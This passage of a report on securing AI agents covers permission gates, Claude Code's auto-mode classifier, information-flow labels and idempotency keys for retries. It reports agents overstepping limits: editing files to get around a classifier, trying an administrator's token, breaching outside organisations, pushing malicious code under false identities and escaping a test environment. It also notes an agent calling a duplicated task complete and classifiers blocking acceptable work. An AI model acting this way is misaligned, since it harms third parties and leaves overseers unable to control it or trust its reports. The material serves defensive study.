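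The evidence on permissions is narrower. Yu wrote one authorised and one unauthorised change for each of five routes, including a built-in tool, a shell command and a plugin. Metis decided all ten correctly, but the test never ran the changes. In another test, Metis blocked a sub-agent's unauthorised action and hid five tools that the sub-agent could have used to get around its limits. When Yu removed both the gate and the tool filter, the action succeeded and all five tools appeared. Yu ran only one case in each condition and didn't remove the protections separately, so the test can't show how much either contributes.

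A test of ten faults and other outcomes also exposed weaknesses. For example, when an operation wrote something and then failed, the partial change remained.

Metis relies on each tool to declare its needs correctly, and Yu doesn't claim that Metis can detect hidden side effects. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, Metis checks Req(*a*) consistently but assumes that Eff(*S*, *a*) lies within Req(*a*).

### Meaningful calls or the system boundary?

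Checks on tool calls can enforce rules much like the ones people would state themselves. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" and calls `delete_records` with a wildcard, a symbol that matches every record. A dispatcher can refuse wildcards in calls to that tool, but at the operating-system level the call would look like nothing more than a program using its normal database connection.

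The loss of meaning at lower levels is called the *semantic gap*, and it also affects ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that an operating system can control which folders a web browser writes to, but the browser has to control which cookies go to which website. For agents, Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects and could express 607 of them (45 percent) as checks on operating-system events. The rest depended on what a file contained or on matters such as writing style.

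Security specialists at Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, put the main check at the tool layer. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they consider default denial there the most important design pattern for agent security. A policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, refuses any call that no rule allows, as Progent does. The agent can't use a newly added tool until someone writes a rule allowing it. The check works even when a planted instruction has taken over the model.

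But default denial covers only the calls that reach the policy engine. It protects the nightly agent well while the agent has four narrow tools and no shell. Once a rule allows the shell, it also allows every program the shell can run, and the results from ActPlane show that a tool-layer check then detects little. The specialists also want a check further down, in each service, that limits an agent's database queries to what its user may see, before any results reach the model.

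The argument for putting checks at the system boundary is coverage. A rule that allows connections only to the gateway applies to a tool call, a script and a program that nobody knew the agent had written. It still applies when the company changes the model or the agent's software. The rule can be simple, but it treats a good deployment and a bad one alike if both use the same connection.

Designers can sometimes place checks at a level that every action passes through and where the action's meaning is clear. An agent that uses a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, which are almost useless for writing rules. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, instead checks the HTTP messages that the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the resulting message shows what it is asking the site to do. However, each site's developers must supply information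 about what the site's messages mean.

Designers combine checks at different levels when no single level is enough. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proposes two layers. The upper layer examines the purpose and content of tool calls, using methods that an attacker may sometimes fool. The lower layer is a small component that checks each effect's type and whether it stays within set limits, and the paper's proof applies only to this component. A planted instruction that gets past the upper layer still can't produce an effect outside the limits, and the upper layer may catch some misuse within them.

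Information from the upper layer also helps an agent recover from a refusal. When Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane with only a generic denial, agents went on to comply after 31.4 percent of detected violations, compared with 97.7 percent when the message explained which rule applied and what to do instead. With 32 rules active, ActPlane's checks slowed a replay of an agent's work by only 1.9 percent.

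For the nightly agent, the gateway could hold the policy, the running counts and the credentials for the database, the hosting platform and the mail service. The sandbox would block every other route to outside systems. The hosting platform's token would cover only the billing program, so a mistake in the gateway couldn't change other services. A judging model could check the report for private details before it was sent. This design puts most of the trust in the gateway, so by Anderson's standard the gateway must be small enough to test thoroughly. That is realistic for four narrow tools but would be much harder if the company later added a general-purpose one.

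## What happens when only some paths are covered?

The nightly agent's gateway can enforce its policy only on requests that reach it. If the agent has another route to the same database, hosting platform or mail service, it may bypass the gateway unintentionally because that route is the easiest way to finish the job.

### Five causes of a gap

| Cause | How it could affect the nightly agent |
|---|---|
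| The check never sees the action | The gateway counts row updates, but a maintenance script that the agent may edit also changes rows |
| A trusted program later acts on the agent's output | The agent can write only in its own folder, but a scheduler outside the sandbox runs a file from that folder each morning |
| A permitted service reaches further than the agent | The agent cannot open outside connections, but the hosting platform can open them while handling its request |
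| Somebody configured the isolation wrongly | The owner believes the network is closed, but an old setting keeps it open |
| Permitted actions combine into a forbidden effect | The agent emails its report to the manager, and another agent publishes part of it |

Unseen actions, trusted programs, far-reaching services and faulty isolation all add effects to *U*, the set of effects that the agent can cause without a check. Even when *U* is empty, actions that each pass a check and comply with their own policy can cause harm in combination.

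A sandbox can check every file an agent writes and still miss harm that occurs later, when a program with more authority reads one of those files. NVIDIA's rule against letting agents edit configuration files prevents one form of this problem. But any file can cause it if a program outside the sandbox treats the file as instructions, so the company running the agent has to find out what reads the agent's output as well as where the agent can write.

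Like the compiler in Hardy's story, services cause trouble by using their own authority to carry out somebody else's request. A sandbox that lets an agent connect to a service also allows whatever that service will do for the agent.

### What Claude Code's permission gate covers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured how much of an agent's work bypassed one product's check. They studied auto mode in Claude Code, which replaces most requests for a person's approval with an automatic decision. Anthropic designed it to treat tool calls in three ways:

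- It allows calls that only read or search.
- It allows edits to files inside the project folder. Checking them would slow down ordinary coding, and developers can review them later through version control.
- It sends everything else, including shell commands, to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user authorised the action. A fast first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

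The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches of a code repository, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets their wording could cover, and whether those targets were in a low-risk or high-risk area. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised the agent to cancel one job, but not the similarly named jobs around it. The researchers identified the authorised targets mechanically from the ticket number, owner and area.

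Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers, with simulated commands that recorded each change. The researchers extracted 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Opus compared each action's targets with the authorised list. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

Anthropic had already published its own error rates. It tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted.

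| Test | Unauthorised actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases | 17% of 52 | 0.4% in 10,000 calls |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

File edits made up 36.8 percent of all actions that changed something. Auto mode did not check these edits, so it allowed every unauthorised one. Even with a perfect check on every edit, it would still have allowed 64 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 45 percent.

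When an agent couldn't find the usual command, it instead edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. The agents weren't trying to evade the classifier. These edits were most common in the file-deletion tasks, where they accounted for 49 of the 78 unauthorised actions that got through.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They represented jobs and stored files as entries in a project file, so editing an entry had the same effect as cancelling a job or deleting a file. Editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a real storage service, but some real projects do work like the test. Many companies describe their servers in text files and run a program that changes the servers to match. An unchecked edit can remove a server as soon as that program runs, before any developer reviews it.

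### Why the error rates differ so much

The two sets of error rates come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 17 percent is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

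This classifier has particular trouble telling similar targets apart. To tell whether a job belongs to the user, it would often need to see the list of jobs the agent retrieved, but Anthropic withholds tool results from it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily authorise a command that overwrites its history.

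The classifier also seemed to react more to the scale of an action than to whose property it affected. It missed 94.4 percent of unauthorised actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6 percent when the wording was broadest, although differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. In high-risk areas it blocked more unauthorised actions, but it also blocked 34.8 percent of acceptable ones, up from 9.2 percent. Overall, agents completed 32.8 percent of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

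Anthropic later tested auto mode on plainly dangerous commands, and its own account confirms the figures Hyrax reported. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that paid testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. So the classifier can be much better than a tired reviewer at spotting an obviously destructive command and still be poor at telling one person's job from another's.

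Ji and colleagues tested the product as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as the state of a repository before a command that could discard work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users can also create gaps. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for example, which is almost the same as allowing any command. Auto mode ignores rules it recognises as this broad, because the commands they allow would otherwise bypass its classifier. Anthropic admits its list of such rules can't be complete.

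### Seeing the command but not its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a check sees a command but not everything the command does. In its two examples, auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. One command ran a compiled deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. The other updated a database's structure but also deleted three tables.

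The paper's system, CAPER, first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a report of what changed. CAPER blocked both commands and explained why, and the agent then completed each task safely another way. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, versus 3.3 seconds for the same model without a report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A sandbox run can reveal changes to local files and databases, but it can't safely show what a live mail service would do with a message.

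A gate that covers the route can stop a persistent agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents under written rules, with an enforcing gate in some runs. One agent tried a blocked operation with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused it seven times, and no attempt reached the simulated service.

Most agents never tried anything the gate would refuse, and it refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, agents overstepped in 4 of 60 runs. The agents' own restraint kept attempts to overstep rare, and the gate stopped the few that occurred. A company that counted only harmful effects could easily credit the gate for the agents' restraint as well.

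Yu argues that a gate should therefore report which routes it covers. Coverage can also change when something fails. In Metis, if a user has chosen to bypass most permission checks and the optional classifier fails, the call goes ahead without the classifier's check.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that tests of models' hacking abilities had affected real systems. The cases differ in which limits the organisations had enforced and which they had only assumed.

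The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

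AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous use. It enforced a boundary around its own systems, which no agent tried to cross. But it only assumed that agents would use the internet for their tools and leave real people alone. Nobody had told them to, and nothing blocked them from doing otherwise. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed it on 28 July.

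*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests, had left it on. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without its standard classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic had enforced one limit by running the tests on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

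The earliest of these incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. An open connection causes no error message, so a mistake like this can last for months. Automatically trying to reach an outside address before each run would have revealed the open connection.

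OpenAI had isolated its agents before the Hugging Face incident, but State of AI reports that they broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

AISI and Anthropic were testing models with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking, so their results can't show how often an ordinary business agent would behave this way. In these tests, a model's training did not make up for a missing boundary. AISI also found that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, but agents also exceeded that scope in some correctly configured runs.

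### How permitted actions combine

Suppose a second agent, the operations manager's assistant, reads the manager's mail and updates the company's public status page. The nightly agent finds 60 malformed postcodes, corrects 50 and lists the other ten in its report. One of the ten is a phone number that a customer typed into the wrong box. In the morning, the assistant copies the list, including the phone number, onto the status page.

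The permissions that matter here are

*A*₁ = {read malformed postcodes, email the manager}

*A*₂ = {read the manager's mail, update the status page}

The nightly agent can't change the status page, and the assistant can't read the customer table. If *E*(*A*) stands for the effects that a set of permissions makes possible, then

*E*(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂) ⊋ *E*(*A*₁) ∪ *E*(*A*₂)

The symbol ⊋ means that the left side contains everything on the right and something more. Here the extra effect is publishing a customer's phone number. A reviewer who examined each agent separately would find no permission to publish customer data. The leak can happen without an attacker and without either agent breaking a rule.

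Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling blocks dangerous combinations within one session. It wouldn't block this combination if each agent had its own session, because neither session's record would contain both the customer data and the public page.

Separate agents can also combine their work on purpose. In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. AISI had run the agents separately, but they could still share information through a public website.

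### Labels that travel with data

*Information-flow control* addresses such leaks by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the data moves. A *confidentiality* label records who may receive the data, and an *integrity* label records how far to trust it. Two rules do most of the work:

data *x* may go to destination *y* only if *L*(*x*) ⊑ *L*(*y*)

*L*(*x* combined with *y*) = *L*(*x*) ⊔ *L*(*y*)

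*L* stands for a label. For confidentiality, ⊑ means "is no more restricted than", and ⊔ takes the stricter of two labels. In the example, the phone number is private, so any report that contains it is private too. The manager's mailbox is allowed to hold private data, but the status page is allowed to hold only public data, so a checker would refuse the assistant's update to the page. Integrity labels could similarly prevent a stranger's text from determining who receives an email.

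The labels have to stay attached to the data at every step. If the mail service drops the "private" label, the assistant receives the list as ordinary text and the second check has no label to use.

Labels are also hard to apply precisely to a language model's output, because the model may draw on anything it has read and a checker usually can't tell which inputs shaped a particular sentence. The cautious choice is to give everything the model writes the strictest label of anything it has read. But after reading one private report, the assistant would then need an exception even to publish "maintenance finished at 3 a.m."

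CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that apply information-flow control to agents, reduce this problem by limiting what the planning model reads. In CaMeL, one model plans from the user's request, and another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool call. FIDES can put a tool's result in a variable, so the agent can pass the result on without reading it.

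Keeping material apart can prevent an agent from doing legitimate work that depends on it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in a separate compartment with its own model. On tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT reduced the success rate by up to 34 percent and wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of legitimate work.

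The researchers, several of whom worked on the permission-gate study, also object that most earlier defences, including CaMeL, depend on a model either to detect attacks or to plan the work, and that an attacker may fool that model. This objection applies more to CaMeL's plan than to its tracking of values, which ordinary code carries out.

### Rules over chains of actions

SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues propose, checks how information has moved between agents and tools. Someone first labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of their messages and tool calls. Its rules describe paths through this graph and specify whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user.

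For the nightly agent and the assistant, a rule might read:

```
if a path leads from   customer table
           to          public status page
then                   ask the operations manager
```

Each step would pass on its own. But when the assistant tried to update the page, the graph would connect that update to the customer table through the report, and SEAgent would ask the manager. Progent's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't express a limit on the whole path.

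The researchers tested SEAgent against planted instructions, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents that misuse another agent's authority. None of the attacks succeeded. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent and, in most settings, rarely blocked legitimate actions. In tests with several agents, it improved success at users' goals by up to 10.7 percent and used over 38 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), with about the same delay.

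SEAgent achieves these results under two strong assumptions, that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker's input prompts them to. But no attacker prompted the agent at PocketOS or the agents in the permission-gate study. SEAgent's rules could still stop an agent that took a forbidden path by mistake, but the attack tests don't measure how often they would.

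The graph must also include every step. If the manager's mail service lies outside SEAgent, the path ends when the report is sent, and a new path starts when the assistant reads it. The rule would then detect no connection between the customer table and the status page.

### Finding dangerous combinations before agents run

A company can also look for such connections before it deploys the agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a graph of which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Under this method, an agent's *effective autonomy* includes the actions of every agent it can reach through the graph.

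A large company would have far too many links to review, so Parisel keeps only those whose possible reach exceeds a chosen threshold. The measure starts from a tree of the company's resources, with the company at the top, departments below it and individual systems below those. For two actions *a* and *b* on different resources,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, counting the company itself as 0. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. If the customer table has *F* = 1.75, its distance from another system in the operations department (*D* = 1) is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Its distance from a system in another department (*D* = 0) is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

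When agents are linked through a shared resource, the link's strength is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. This definition can hide the leak in the example. The nightly agent writes to the customer table and the manager's mailbox, both in operations. If the assistant reads only that mailbox, the link scores about 0.22, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it from the graph, even though the assistant can publish to a website in another department. If the company treated the email as direct communication between the agents, the score would take publishing into account and be about 0.88.

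Parisel presents the score as a way to find risky configurations, not as evidence that data actually moves along a link. The proposal includes a worked example but no measurements from a real company, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the score would raise or how many leaks it would miss. Most of the work in using the score is listing each agent's permissions and keeping the list current.

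In return, the company may find a link it can remove. The manager could have the nightly reports sent to a mailbox the assistant can't read. The status page would then need another source for its maintenance news, such as a fixed message about whether the job had finished.

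## How can a retried action take effect only once?

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the nightly agent's gateway asks the hosting platform to deploy version 8.2 of the billing program, and no reply comes. After 30 seconds the gateway reports a timeout to the agent. The agent can't tell from the timeout which of three cases applies: the request was lost on the way and nothing ran, the platform deployed the program but the reply was lost, or the request is still on its way and could take effect a minute from now.

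The policy allows one deployment a night, but the agent can't use that limit to decide whether to retry. If the gateway counts the first attempt and refuses another, the company may get no deployment. If the gateway doesn't count it, a retry may produce two.

### One timeout, three histories

Suppose every request that reaches the platform starts a new deployment. A *blind retry* immediately sends the request again. This works if the original was lost. If the platform has already acted on the original, or receives it later, it deploys the program twice.

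A more careful agent first checks the platform's list of recent deployments. If version 8.2 is on the list, the agent stops. If it isn't, the agent retries, which is right if the original request was lost. But a delayed request isn't on the list either, so the agent retries then too, and the original request arrives afterwards.

The gateway could instead attach an *idempotency key* to the request, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeat. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the gateway puts the key `deploy-billing-2026-10-07` on both the original and the retry, whichever arrives first starts the deployment, and the other only gets a copy of the result.

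| What happened to the original request | Deployments after a blind retry | After a check, then a retry if nothing appears | After a retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It got lost before it ran | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still on its way | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The postcode corrections need this protection less. Setting row 4021 to "SW1A 1AA" twice leaves the same postcode as setting it once, and an update that applies only if the old postcode is present does nothing the second time. Engineers call such operations *idempotent*, which deployments and emails are not.

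### Why checking cannot settle the matter

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking closes the gap in the middle column. The proof compares two worlds in which a request without a key times out at time *t*₀. The request never runs in the *absent* world, but runs at *t*₀ + δ in the *late* world. A completed deployment may also take a further time λ to appear on the list.

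Take any recovery policy that chooses its next step only from what the agent has observed, and suppose that in the absent world it always gets the job done within time *T* of the timeout. Then:

1. In the absent world, only another request can produce the deployment, so the policy sends one by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In a late world where δ is greater than *T* + λ, the original has not run by then. Every check up to that moment returns the same answer as in the absent world.
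3. The policy has the same observations in both worlds, so it sends another request in the late world too.
4. The original then runs, and the program has been deployed twice.

A better model has the same problem, because it has no evidence to tell the two worlds apart. Making the policy wait longer before retrying increases *T*, but the policy still fails if the delay is longer than that. A policy that never retries would avoid duplicates, but it would leave the job undone in the absent world.

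The argument fails if the delay has a known limit. If the platform guarantees that no request runs more than Δ after its timeout, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, check once and trust the answer. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### Why a reused key is enough

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) suggests that a service can help an agent in this position either by supplying evidence that distinguishes the possible histories or by making the same next step safe in all of them. A key makes the next step safe without revealing which history occurred.

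Li's second proposition assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. It also assumes that if a batch of changes breaks off partway, a repeat resumes where the batch stopped. The agent keeps sending the same request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

- There is at most one effect, because the original, every retry and any copy that the network delivers twice all carry the same key.
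- There is at least one effect, because the agent keeps sending until the service confirms it.

A retry with the same key therefore results in exactly one deployment, provided the service eventually answers and the key is still valid. According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a key protects a retry only if the operation and its contents are unchanged and the service still stores the key, which it does for 24 hours in the paper's example. If the nightly agent left a failed deployment for the next night's run and retried at 2:05, the platform might already have deleted the key. The agent would then need proof that the original attempt had ended without an effect and could not run later, which an empty list of deployments doesn't provide.

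### What agents did in 25,930 runs

Li tested agents in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, databases, social media posts and deployments. LIMBO can introduce twelve kinds of fault into an agent's work, such as a lost reply, a *late commit* (a timed-out request that runs afterwards) or a *redelivery* (a successful request that the network delivers twice). A program graded each run against an *effect ledger*, a record, hidden from the agents, of the effects that took place. It counted a duplicate even if the agent later undid it, since a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

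The 25,930 runs covered nine models. Some used a minimal loop, and others used one of three production *harnesses* (the software around a model): GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI. Every task ended with a request that each action happen exactly once, except when Li was testing the wording.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The write ran, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
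| The write ran, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost replies because they checked before retrying, but the same check didn't work on late commits. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after Claude had sent it, and Claude reported the task as completed.

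All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried after a late commit produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited out the documented lag in the list, but the relevant delay was the time the request itself would take to arrive. Among 84 runs in which the agent never retried, 99 percent ended with exactly one effect.

GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25 percent of late commits, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68 percent. In one run, Astra asked the on-call operator instead of guessing. Good judgement made almost no difference on redelivery, because the agent receives an ordinary success message with no sign of a problem.

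Being able to check could even increase duplication. Agents duplicated 13 percent of writes that they had no way to look up afterwards, compared with 28 to 31 percent of the non-idempotent writes that they could look up. The frontier models asked the operator in 87 percent of cases when they had no list to consult, but relied on the list when they had one. The nightly agent has no operator to ask at 2 a.m., so its safest substitute would be to mark the deployment as uncertain and leave it for the morning.

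Li also removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a check could resolve, mostly in the weaker models, and from 58 to 71 percent on late commits. The sentence is clearly worth including, but even with it, more than half of late commits led to duplicates.

The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicates in 26 to 30 percent of runs across the minimal loop and the three products. But when Li added a layer underneath the model that automatically resent failed requests up to three times without telling the model, as many programs do by default, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72 to 50 percent. The nightly agent's gateway should therefore never resend a deployment or an email on its own unless the request carries a key.

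### Keys compared with waiting

Originally, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys. Li then added key support to every non-idempotent write and repeated the tests with four models. The duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. It fell from 61 to 9 percent in runs with late commits, and from 74 to 7 percent in runs with redeliveries. The agents needed no training to use the keys, and attached them in 98 percent of runs once the tool descriptions mentioned them.

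When a service has no keys, the obvious alternative is to wait before retrying. Li tested this with a program that held back each retry for a set time and then checked whether the original had run. Late requests always arrived after 90 seconds in one version, while in the other the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Approach | Exactly one effect, 90-second delay | Average length of run | Exactly one effect, varying delay | Average length of run |
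|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 min | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys, attached automatically | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting two minutes worked better than the keys when the delay was short and fixed. When the delay varied, an hour's wait was too short in 18 percent of the simulated worlds. A nightly job can wait much longer than an hour because nobody needs the new billing program before morning, so waiting is a more reasonable fallback for it than for an assistant with a customer on the line. Waiting doesn't help with redelivery, though, because there is no error to trigger the wait.

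The program that attached keys automatically was part of a *guard* that also checked before retries. On services without keys, this guard sometimes increased duplicates. It told the model that it would verify any repeated request, and GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 percent of late commits instead of 12. GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on late commits rose from 50 to 71 percent, because the guard's check couldn't detect a delayed request either.

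LIMBO introduced the faults deliberately, so all these percentages apply only once a fault has occurred. They don't measure how often real services run a request late. If the hosting platform ran one request in 10,000 late, an agent that duplicated 56 percent of those late requests would deploy twice about once in 49 years. If the platform ran one in 100 late, a double deployment would happen about twice a year.

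The services were also simulated. Li modelled them on documented conventions, and they handled keys exactly as documented, but real services may have bugs or discard keys early. The 84 percent depends on the two-hour range of delays, which Li chose. Li designed the tests of waiting and of keys on every write after registering the original plan, so they are exploratory. The proofs don't depend on any of this, and the same pattern follows from them.

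### How keys fail

Li traced the duplicates that remained after every write accepted a key. In 432 retries after a late commit, the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the original attempt had carried no key, and 68 percent of these led to duplicates. Adding a key to the retry can't prevent a duplicate if the original request didn't carry the same key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one. Both produced duplicates because the service couldn't connect the two requests.

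A misleading label can also make a model choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues told models that a request had timed out, gave them its original key and explained that no other key would protect the retry. Some prompts also displayed an unrelated key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the unrelated key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it called the same string an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose the correct key every time. The test used only four simulated software tasks, but stray keys could easily turn up in an agent's logs.

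An action can also take effect twice when an agent restarts after a crash, because the agent plans again and may word its request differently. An ordinary program would usually build the same request. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that replaying a failed task assumes repeatable execution, which language models don't offer. If the nightly agent wrote "50 postcodes corrected" before the crash and "Corrected 50 postcodes" after it, a key computed from the email's text would change, and the mail service would send both emails. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees a single effect per tool call when an agent resumes from a saved point.

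A key is also useless if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to every call that changed something, but only three of its twelve workflows used services that honoured them. After a lost reply, two commercial models recovered in 33 percent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. When Sah and colleagues made every service honour keys, recovery rose to 97 percent and duplicates disappeared. An owner should therefore test a service by sending the same harmless request twice with one key and counting how many times it takes effect.

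An action that fails partway is harder to retry safely. A deployment, for example, may start the new version of a program and then fail before it switches customers over. A key that only identifies the repeat doesn't complete the remaining step, so Li's proof has to assume that the service resumes interrupted work. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows partway, agents with keys never recovered, though these services ignored keys anyway. Checking the state first worked only for a cloud deployment, where the agent found the new version already running, skipped the second deployment and switched the traffic. In the other three workflows, the check couldn't detect the partial changes or the agent couldn't repair them. An agent in that position may have to undo the work instead.

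### What should the key be made from?

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the request:

key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time bucket)

The result is a digest, like those used for approvals. The time bucket is the interval, such as an hour, in which the request falls. Including it lets the agent repeat the same action later on purpose. But if the buckets changed on the hour, a request sent at 1:59 and a retry sent at 2:01 would have different keys, and the service would carry out both.

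Sah and colleagues build the key from the task's identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, leaving out the time. The key stays the same after a restart if the agent repeats its arguments exactly, but it treats two identical calls within a task as one, even if the user wanted both. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected fields of the request. For the nightly email, those could be the date and the recipient, so that rewording the email wouldn't change the key. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes deriving keys from an identifier for the whole task and saving every model output so that a restarted agent can reuse it.

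The nightly agent can use a simpler method, because its policy allows one deployment and one email per night. The gateway can make each key from the run's start date and the action's name, then save the key and the exact request before sending the request. The model never handles the key, so it can't omit it, alter it or mix it up with another. A second deployment request that night would carry the same key, so the platform itself would enforce the nightly limit for as long as it stored the key.

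Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine their key with a check before each retry. After an ambiguous reply, their program waits and then tests whether the intended result is in place. It reports success if the result is there, resends the request with the same key if it isn't, and waits to check again if the test is inconclusive. The test has to cover the whole result, because an invoice record can exist without its amount.

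They tried this on two simulated tasks with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 runs. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72 to 20 percent in the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent in the invoice task. The success rate in the customer task rose from 64 to 100 percent.

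The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys, whereas a frontier model would usually check unprompted. When Li added a similar check before retries in LIMBO, without the keys, the share of runs with exactly the right effects stayed at 77 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59 to 62 percent for a weaker Microsoft model. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that separated checking from retrying. Blind retries led to duplicates in about 42 percent of runs, checking and then retrying in 28 percent, and checking without ever retrying in 20 percent. They did not measure what the keys contributed.

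### Finding out what happened

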